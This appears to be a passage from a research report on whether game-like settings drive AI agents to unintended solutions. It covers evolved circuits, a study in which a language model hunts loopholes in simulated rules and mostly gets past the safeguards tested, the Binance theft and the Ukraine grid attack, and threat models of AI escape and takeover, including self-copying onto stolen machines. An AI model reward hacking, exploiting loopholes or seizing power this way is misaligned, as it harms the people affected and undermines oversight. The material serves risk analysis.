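Ordinary software usually combines exact states, fast retries, automatic checks and undiscovered flaws, so evidence from software alone can't show which of these features lead agents to unintended solutions. Settings with only some of the features make a better test. If the features are the cause, unintended solutions should appear in physical and social settings that have them and be rarer in those that don't.

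### Circuits evolved on real hardware

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search for a circuit design in which every candidate ran on a real chip instead of in a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. Thompson used one corner of ten by ten cells. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the signal with a clock or a capacitor, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, and the circuit had to distinguish periods about 100,000 times as long, which many people thought impossible.

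The search began with 50 random designs. For each one, a computer reset the chip, loaded the design, played ten half-second bursts of two tones in random order and measured the output. The score was the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. The computer then bred the next 50 designs, mostly from the higher scorers. A trial took five seconds, and 5,000 generations came to about 250,000 trials over two to three weeks, while Thompson was busy with another project.

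The final circuit seemed to do the job perfectly, but it did not work as digital circuits are supposed to. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Several of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, effects that no conventional design would rely on.

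*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes in detail the circuit mentioned earlier, which picked up radio signals from nearby computers. The aim was to make ten transistors oscillate at 25 kilohertz without any capacitors. Layzell's first attempts rewarded only oscillation. They failed because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so the search had nothing to improve. He then also rewarded any strong output signal.

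In half of the 20 runs, this produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some high-scoring circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory instead of oscillating stably, with tracks on the circuit board serving as the aerial. The signals stayed steady enough over the two milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score.

The radio is a case of reward hacking, because it scored well without doing what Layzell wanted. Thompson's circuit did the assigned job, and he had wanted the search to use the chip's physics freely, so the circuit is more like a surprising strategy such as Move 37.

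Both searches used physical equipment that a computer could reconfigure, so their conditions were much like those in a game. No setting could damage Thompson's chip, so failures were harmless. Layzell's equipment took only about eight milliseconds to load a circuit, let it settle and measure it. Scoring was automatic and rewarded partial progress. Thompson's earlier attempts scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1, and they failed, much as a search would in the lock example without the light.

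### Finding a solution and reusing it

Neither experiment had exact states. A reset cleared the signals inside Thompson's chip but did not restore its temperature. The circuit became slightly unreliable when he heated the chip with a 60-watt bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. When he loaded the design onto another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and the search needed 100 more generations to recover perfect performance.

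Layzell's oscillators were more fragile. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some circuits stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after the computer reloaded them, but only if it set the switches in the original order.

Exact states therefore seem to matter less for finding an unintended solution than for reusing it elsewhere. Unlike an exploit for a program, a trick that depends on the physics of one chip may need adjusting for the next. Some physical games also lack exact states. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. A pinball machine keeps score and lets the player start again within seconds,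 but nobody can replay a winning game by repeating the same movements, so a trick is worth learning only if it works from a range of positions.

The experiments also count against the idea that physical settings have fewer openings than software. Bird and Layzell argue that a real circuit can respond to anything that reaches it, including influences a programmer would have left out of a simulation. Their evolved oscillators did not oscillate in simulation, although the simulation included the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits. This reverses the usual reality gap, in which a trick works in the simulator but fails on the real machine.

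### When each trial is slow

If physical settings are full of overlooked effects, agents may fail to find them because each trial takes too much time and money. Thompson's 250,000 trials took about two weeks at five seconds each. At an hour each they would take 28 years, and at one a day nearly 700 years. Running trials in parallel shortens the wait but requires buying more equipment, whereas an extra copy of a program costs very little.

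The harm from mistakes can be a bigger obstacle than the price of equipment. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare chess with driving in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The program AlphaZero played chess against itself and within hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic tests and those tests supplied better data. This took more than two decades because developers could expand the tests only as far as was safe.

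This fits the argument from games, but it's weak evidence that unintended solutions are rare where trials are slow. Few agents have searched by trial and error in such settings, so there have been few chances to observe an unintended solution. The two evolved circuits are also striking cases that people remember, like the stories in Lehman and colleagues' collection.

Unintended solutions from software can also carry over into slower settings. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when the developers tested it on their own data, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. Stored medical records are game-like because a program can make predictions from them repeatedly and score them at once.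 Developers can therefore unintentionally build a shortcut into a tool and bring it into a hospital, where the mistake takes much longer to find and can harm patients.

### Loopholes in 72 simulated rule systems

Social settings are harder to test because a real tax system can't be restarted. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations instead. Each of its 72 environments has a set of rules, a role to play and a way of scoring points. The 32 historical environments are based on real rules with loopholes that people found and institutions later closed, such as US rules on share trading by company insiders. The researchers removed the later fixes and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 environments contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 transfer those loopholes to invented worlds.

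In one historical environment, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved on an airline ticket and 50 points for arriving. A known loophole is hidden-city ticketing, in which the traveller buys a cheaper ticket that connects through the real destination and gets off there.

The agent in training was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small downloadable language model. It saw the rules and the scoring, but nobody told it to look for loopholes. In each round, it wrote a batch of plans in ordinary language. A second model, Google's Gemini-3-flash, translated each plan into actions from a fixed list, worked out their effects from instructions written in advance, and added up the points. The agent never saw the list or the instructions. A plan that was malformed or broke one of the fixes added so far earned nothing. Any other plan earned

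R = η + q

where q is the plan's rank within its batch, on a scale from 0 to 1, and η is 1 if the plan beat the best score so far and 0.5 if it didn't. After each round, the system wrote a fix for every loophole that had worked and added it to the next prompt. To keep earning the full reward, the agent therefore had to find plans that scored higher and that no earlier fix ruled out.

After training on the historical environments, the agent's plans covered 61% of the real fixes in the answer key, and 91% of the strategies it found matched at least one real fix. Liu and colleagues also had the untrained model write the same number of plans all at once, without feedback. The table gives the share of known fixes each approach covered.

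| Environments | With training | Same number of plans, no training |
|---|---|---|
| Historical (32) | 61.3% | 53.8% |
| Planted loopholes (20) | 52.0% | 44.2% |
| Invented worlds (20) | 52.1% | 60.6% |

Most of the ability was already present before training, and in the invented worlds the untrained model did better. People have written a lot about tricks such as hidden-city ticketing, so the model may have recalled many of the historical loopholes instead of working them out. However, an agent trained only on the historical rules beat agents trained directly on the two other groups by more than 15 percentage points, which suggests that training taught something more general. That comparison uses the best of several saved versions of the agent, and this inflates the result.

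### The judging model and the safeguards

Gemini-3-flash both played the part of society and judged whether a plan matched a known fix. Liu and colleagues checked its judgments on 100 pairs of plans and fixes, and it agreed with the final human label on 93. The task is not clear-cut even for people, since the first two human judges agreed on only 83.

The paper's detailed example suggests that the matching was generous. One airline plan recommends hidden-city tickets, hand luggage only (because checked bags go on to the final city), and keeping frequent-flyer accounts separate from such bookings. The paper credits it with matching nine of the ten known fixes. But four of the ten concern return tickets, back-to-back bookings, one-way fares and visa checks, none of which the plan mentions, so at least three of the nine matches must be indirect. The plan also gets credit for exploiting weak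 auditing of fuel surcharges, although it only tells the traveller to include surcharges when comparing prices, as any careful shopper would. If only loopholes that a plan explains how to use were counted, the figure would probably be lower than 61%.

The safeguards tested did little to prevent the behaviour. The model often refused direct requests for loopholes, but almost never refused when the same task was presented as maximising a score. When asked to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the first loophole but did not much change how many the agent eventually found. In three high-stakes environments, the most effective change to training was to make the agent's plans less varied. This reduced the average share of fixes covered from 70% to 57%, but any useful search needs that variety.

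Closing loopholes one at a time had mixed results. In five environments where training ran for 100 rounds instead of 10, the agent kept finding new loopholes, up to 65 in the airline case. In four of the five, however, the best scores came in the first half of training, and none of the agent's plans passed in the final round. The fixes seem to have made loopholes less profitable and harder to use.

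### What the simulation leaves out

Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism and do not claim to measure real damage. The main thing missing from their simulation is a court, where a judge can ask what a rule is for or apply a different law. The simulation treats any plan as valid if it breaks none of the listed fixes.

US drug patents show the difference. The Hatch–Waxman Act lets a brand-name manufacturer delay a cheaper generic rival in some patent disputes. Manufacturers used to stack several 30-month delays, but in 2003 Congress limited them to one. Some then paid rivals to settle disputes and stay out of the market. No federal statute bans these payments outright, but the Supreme Court held in 2013 that such deals could violate competition law. A company that checked its plan only against the patent rules would have missed this risk.

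In the simulation, the agent's first fixes followed the same order, with the 30-month limit first and restrictions on settlements next. It then produced limits on switching patients to slightly changed drugs, which by 2026 existed only in bills that Congress had not passed. The model may have read about the whole debate, so this apparent foresight could be recall.

The real sequence also took ten years, while the simulation closed each loophole after one round. Real institutions are easier to exploit in that a profitable loophole can stay open for years, but they are harder to exploit in other ways. The simulation includes penalties such as a suspended account, but their effects follow fixed instructions. Real officials can become suspicious of one taxpayer, reopen old returns or ask why a transaction took place. A company that tries an aggressive scheme may wait years to learn whether it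 worked, and it can't erase the attempt and start again.

These differences bear on Schneier's view that ambiguity protects human institutions from AI. The small model easily read rules in ordinary language and suggested ways around them, so vague wording no longer does much to prevent a search for loopholes. But ambiguity still makes it hard to know whether a suggestion works. The real setting has no automatic check for this, so the researchers had to build one by writing the consequences into each environment. They did this because people and language models gave inconsistent answers when asked directly what a plan would do to society.

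The study therefore supports the causal premise only in part. It shows that an agent can find loopholes in social rules once someone supplies fast retries and a check, but it doesn't test matching environments without them. The premise also shouldn't be stated too strongly, because people found all the historical loopholes in the answer key without being able to reset anything. They had plenty of time, a lot of money at stake and many competitors trying different schemes. The four features make unintended solutions faster and easier to find, but people can find them without all four.

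### Do games mislead about the wider world?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that games give misleading intuitions about how far AI can surpass people. In their view, machines dominate chess because people calculate slowly, and few other tasks depend on speed in this way. When a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole system. They think chance limits how well anyone can do at many other tasks, and that people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

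AI as Normal Technology bears more directly on unintended solutions where it discusses experiments on people. Learning something new about society often requires such experiments, from drug trials to economic policy, and the essay argues that societies probably won't and shouldn't let AI developers expand them rapidly. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so an agent may have to learn it separately in each workplace. The pair's newsletter of the same name adds that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

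Simulation is one way to avoid experiments on people, but Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that an accurate simulation needs a great deal of real-world data. A chess program can look many moves ahead because the game has no randomness or hidden information, but someone simulating an economy must first find out how it works.

The strongest reply is that a better learner needs fewer trials. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, and there is no reason why AI should always need more data than people do. By the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, an agent with only 20 attempts needs about a 14% chance of success on each to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An agent that understands its setting well may reach that level. The untrained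 model's results in the simulated rule systems support this, since it covered about half of the known fixes without any feedback.

The reply is weaker where the check is slow. Teenagers learning to drive see immediately when the car drifts out of its lane, but someone with a clever tax scheme doesn't know whether it is lawful until an official or a court decides. Needing fewer trials would help, but a better learner still has to wait for each answer. Even *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that there is a real gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably, and that adoption is slow where safety is critical.

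The AI Futures Project also notes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day. No one can reset a person, but an AI company could try each message on a new group of people. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 31,000 people per message to distinguish a message that persuades 5.5% of people from one that persuades 5%. With that many conversations, the company could compare thousands of messages a day if a program could check the results, for example by recording whether each person clicked on a link. Online advertising is therefore much closer to a game than an election is, even when the ads are meant to influence the election.

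Authorities can also make a social setting less like a game. Automated high-speed trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices. Regulators then introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too sharply and so interrupt the programs' rapid retries.

Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about society without weakening the argument about software. Their case rests largely on damaging mistakes, slow experiments and results that are hard to measure, and a private copy of a program has few of these problems. Their case also helps supply the premise missing from the original argument, that physical and social settings have the four features to a lesser degree.

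### Six settings compared

The scores below are judgements based on the evidence so far. Outside software, a flaw means a gap between a rule and its purpose, or a physical effect that nobody took into account. Chess scores high on everything except flaws. AlphaZero's results fit this, since it became stronger than any human player by finding better moves within the rules rather than by exploiting flaws in them.

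| Setting | Exact states | Fast retries | Automatic checks | Undiscovered flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | High: a short record captures the whole position | High: a program can play huge numbers of games | High: the rules define a win | Low: the rules are few and players know them thoroughly |
| Local program | High: a copy can match every bit | High: an agent can restore a saved state in moments | High for exploits, lower for the quality of ordinary work | High: most programs contain bugs that nobody has found |
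| Live network | Medium: the data are exact, but users change them and outsiders can't see them all | Medium: attempts are quick, but defenders can shut the agent out | Medium: a login works or fails, but a decoy can imitate success | High: many programs and settings interact |
| Tax code | Medium: the text is exact, but people dispute its meaning | Low: a ruling can take years, and failure can bring penalties | Low: officials and courts decide | High: detailed rules leave gaps between wording and purpose |
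| Chemistry laboratory | Medium: chemists can repeat the settings, but materials and temperatures vary slightly | Low to medium: reactions take time and use up materials, though robots can run some in parallel | Medium: instruments can measure a yield but may miss a hazard | High: impurities and side reactions can have unexpected effects |
| Election | Low: nobody can record or restore what voters think | Low: the next one may be years away | Medium: the count gives a clear winner but doesn't show what caused the win | Medium: the rules have gaps, but rival parties and courts look out for them |

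## Where early general AI acts and what software controls

AI companies now publish figures on what people use agents for. They support the premise that early general AI acts mostly through software in 2026, but the mix of uses is changing quickly, and some of what an agent does through a computer affects people more than it affects software.

### What people use agents for

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the broadest figures, covering 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built on the company's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message.

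Three other reports cover particular products. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) sorts about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent, by their main purpose. The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) classifies what people got from ordinary chats and from Cowork, an agent for office work. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) describes the users of Codex, which began as a programming agent.

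| What the report counts | Software work | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by customers' agents | Nearly 50% | Customer service, sales, finance and other fields, at no more than a few percent each |
| Claude Code sessions | 56% writing, fixing or testing code; 17% operating software; 14% exploring it or planning changes | 13% data analysis or prose |
| Chat and Cowork conversations | About a sixth produce code or other technical work | About a third produce explanations, advice and similar replies; another third produce written documents |
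| Codex users | Developers are the largest group | About 20% are knowledge workers in other fields |

Counting AI agents' tool calls overstates software's dominance, as Anthropic acknowledges, because repairing a program can take dozens of calls while answering a customer may take only a few. Suppose a coding job takes 50 calls and a customer-service job takes three. If 500 of every 1,000 calls are for coding and 30 are for customer service, the agents are doing ten jobs of each kind.

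The chat figures probably understate how much of agents' work is software, because programmers have been moving from chat to agents. In its March Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs made up 35% of conversations on its consumer website. According to PPC Land, the share of these tasks had fallen by 18% on the website since August 2025 but had risen by 14% in the API, which customers' own programs use.

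About 30% of respondents to Anthropic's survey of Claude users worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Jobs in construction, transport and food preparation were under-represented in both the survey and the usage data.

### Acting through a computer

An agent that emails a customer to refuse a refund acts mainly on the customer, not on software. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, which is still about 8,000 actions. It gave sending an email to a customer as an example.

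Whether an action can be reversed doesn't show whether it reaches people, so the 0.8% is not the share of actions that do. If an agent drafts an email that an employee sends later, the agent's action is reversible, but the result is not. Deleting a database that has no backup is irreversible but happens entirely in software. None of the four reports measures how much of agents' work reaches people or machines directly. Anthropic did find groups of tool calls about moving containers of metallic sodium in laboratories and responding to fires, but could not tell which actions were real and which were simulated.

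Office work is also less game-like than programming. An agent can quickly undo a change to a spreadsheet, but no program can check whether the sales forecast in it is right.

This kind of work is growing quickly. In June 2026 OpenAI said the number of knowledge workers using Codex was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. If knowledge workers grew by 30% a month and developers by 10%, knowledge workers would go from a fifth of users to half in about eight months. OpenAI also reports that the number of non-developers using Codex through organisations' accounts rose 189-fold from August 2025, though growth that large usually starts from a very small number.

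*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) shows how fast a whole company can change the way it uses AI. At OpenAI, departments such as legal and recruiting hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April it produced about 20% of those departments' AI output, and within another month about 75%. Other companies will probably take longer, because OpenAI's staff know the models unusually well and face no limits on use. Among people using OpenAI's tools at its customer organisations, only 17.3% had used Codex in the previous four weeks.

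The premise is therefore roughly true of the actions agents take in 2026. It may soon stop being true of the jobs people give them, because more and more of those jobs succeed only if a person finds the result useful or convincing.

### Robots

Robots challenge the premise more directly. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

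The simulated result is more informative about general AI, because it suggests that a model built for many kinds of work can also control a body. But it is subject to the reality gap, and 61% is far too low for most jobs. The factory result involved real parts, but only one narrow task.

Even a 96% success rate may be expensive in a factory. If the rate applies to each part, a robot that handles 500 parts in a shift fails 20 times, and a person may have to pick up what it dropped. The same failure rate would matter far less for an agent working on a copy of a program, because the agent can reset the copy.

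Robots will probably also spread more slowly than software agents, since somebody has to build and install each one. Johnston and colleagues make a similar comparison with electrification, which often required companies to redesign their plants, whereas a company can try a new way of working with agents fairly cheaply. The premise could therefore hold for several more years even if models learn to control robots much sooner.

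Robots would also let an intruder do more through software. Each robot runs on a program, usually one its maker can update remotely, so anyone who gains control of that program can move physical objects. As robots become more common, a smaller share of AI's work will be in software, but an attack on software will be able to do more damage.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) summarises the company's first report, which traces the attack to June. An engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program that installs other programs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the login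 details, but by then the attackers had learned who worked on its wallets, the systems that store and move its coins.

In September the attackers approached another engineer through a genuine recruitment site. The interviewer shared social media accounts with personal photos and videos to win the engineer's trust, according to Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026). After a second interview, with a supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a programming exercise onto a work computer. The exercise contained malicious code that Binance's security software did not detect.

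On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet engineers. On one machine they found a token, a digital pass that let its holder run new programs on the company's servers. Nine days later they used stolen login details to run a script that reached the service for approving transfers from the wallets.

The attackers took the first 233 million coins, of a cryptocurrency called XRP, in four minutes. Binance suspended withdrawals, but the attackers had also given themselves permissions on the Ethereum blockchain, where the suspension had no effect. Binance had divided control of its keys among several parties to prevent theft, so it could not use a single key to cancel those permissions quickly. The last theft came nearly four hours after the first.

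### How much of it needed AI

Very little of the attack seems to have needed AI. The day after the theft, analysts told The National that they saw no sign of AI use (*Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn*, 2026). Binance later reported that the attackers had misused its own AI tool, but Mynavi News points out that the company did not say which function they had abused, so they might have managed without the tool.

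In UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, said the other steps did not require a language model. They depended on an infected installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused login details and overly broad permissions. After the theft, the thieves made thousands of transactions in a short time to hide where the money had gone. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz report in *Cyber Heist* that the analysis firm Chainalysis took this as a sign of automation. However, an ordinary script can automate transactions.

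The theft is therefore weak evidence about what AI agents can do alone, but good evidence about how much anyone can do with control of the right software. The attackers took more than four months to reach the approval service, then began emptying the wallets within minutes. Much of the preparation consisted of deceiving engineers. After the deception, the attackers had to get from one employee's computer to the most protected servers. That stage is closer to what cyber ranges test, and GPT-6.2 Astra has got through a hardened range in hours.

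AI can also help with the deception. The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026) describes a separate North Korean campaign that used deepfakes (realistic fake videos) and fraudulent online meetings to steal more than $400 million in 18 months. A criminal who develops a convincing fake interview can reuse it on many engineers, although each victim may report it.

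The attackers found it harder to keep the money than to take it, because some issuers of digital coins can freeze them, and several did. *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that more than $2.7 billion had been frozen by 12 November, about 43% of what the attackers took. The FBI also asked exchanges to block payments linked to the theft. Ari Redbord of the analysis firm TRM Labs predicted that the thieves would split up the money and launder it through smaller exchanges, possibly over months (Associated Press, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*, 2026). Binance replaced 98% of the missing coins from its own funds and promised to repay its customers.

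That still left the thieves with about $3.6 billion, so the response limited the theft without defeating it.

### The attack on Ukraine's power grid

An attack on physical equipment can be easier to reverse. In December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. Months earlier, they had got into the companies' office networks through malicious email attachments, then stolen the login details that staff used to reach the control systems remotely. They used those systems to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They also wiped computers, disabled the devices that passed commands to the substations, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage.

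Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and the power was back within about six hours. The attackers had complete control of the software for a while, but they could not use it to stop people from operating the breakers manually. The damage to the control systems lasted much longer, and two months later the companies were still running with limited automatic control.

### What limits the reach of software

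Manual controls help only if enough people know how to use them. The Ukrainian companies had crews who were used to working by hand. A company that has automated its substations and let its crews go may still have manual controls but nobody nearby to operate them.

Recovery time also depends on the number of sites attacked. If the available crews can restore ten substations an hour, they need five hours to restore 50 and about three weeks to restore 5,000. An attacker might be able to use one exploit on thousands of sites at once, but the defenders could not multiply their crews in the same way.

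Separate networks can keep an attacker away from the most important systems. Exchanges such as Binance keep some coins in "cold" wallets, which have no internet connection, and others in "hot" wallets, which are connected. The thieves drained hot wallets. A security specialist quoted by The National said exchanges accept the extra risk of hot wallets because customers expect quick service. Many power stations and factories also separate their machinery from their office computers, but somebody usually wants remote access for repairs or data, and each connection weakens the separation. AISI's simulated industrial network stopped Mythos Preview at first, but it did not stop a later version.

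AI agents add to this problem because an agent is more useful when it can reach more systems. If a company lets one agent read email, change code and deploy programs, anyone who gains control of that agent can use it to move between systems that used to be separate.

Physical processes can also give defenders time. If a tank takes six hours to overflow after an attacker opens a valve, staff have six hours to notice and close the valve. The delay is useless if they rely on a sensor the attacker controls, so an independent gauge may help more than faster software. Some machines also have mechanical limits, such as a relief valve that opens at a certain pressure whatever the computer commands.

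Finally, many kinds of power depend on cooperation, so an attacker loses some control when people discover the attack. The Binance thieves could make a computer transfer coins, but exchanges could still refuse to accept them. Someone who breaks into a ministry's computers can send false instructions, but officials may phone to check any that seem strange, and may stop following instructions from those computers once they learn of the break-in.

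### Two readings for catastrophic risk

One reading of this evidence is that a small, game-like part of the world controls much of the rest. Computers switch power, record who owns what, route goods and carry the messages people use to coordinate. An agent that is good at finding software flaws could cause enormous physical and social harm without being good at physical or social work. It would only need to reach the software that controls these systems, much as the Binance thieves gained billions of dollars through one approval service.

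The Ukrainian case offers limited reassurance because the attackers hit three regional power companies in a country where the rest of the grid, the telephones and the roads still worked. If an attack disabled electricity, payments and communications across a continent, repair crews might have no fuel and no way to receive instructions. Such an attack would require exploits for many different systems, or a flaw in something they all use. It could kill a great many people even if the attacker lost control of every system within a few days.

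The other reading is that the steps from intrusion to lasting power happen in settings that are not game-like. To hold on to power, an attacker has to avoid discovery, keep machines running, pay or persuade people, and respond when opponents change their plans. The attacker can't reset and try again, and it may take months to find out whether an action worked. Success at one step also tends to provoke resistance at the next. The size of the Binance theft, for example, brought in the FBI, the courts and the coin issuers within days. An agent's skill at breaking into networks is therefore poor evidence that it could carry out the later steps.

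This reading gives good reason to doubt that an AI could turn a successful intrusion into control of a country, but much less reason to doubt that it could cause a long blackout. It also doesn't cover everything an AI might try to keep. An AI system's program is software, so it could store copies of itself on stolen machines and pay for more machines with stolen money. The owners of the stolen machines could still switch them off, but only after finding the copies.

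The hardest steps also matter less to an attacker that already has people and territory. North Korea can spend stolen cryptocurrency on weapons because it has officials, factories and an army. An AI acting alone would have to recruit people to do such work, and each recruit could expose it. A government or company that used AI to attack its rivals would already have staff, so it could turn access to software into lasting power more easily than a rogue agent.
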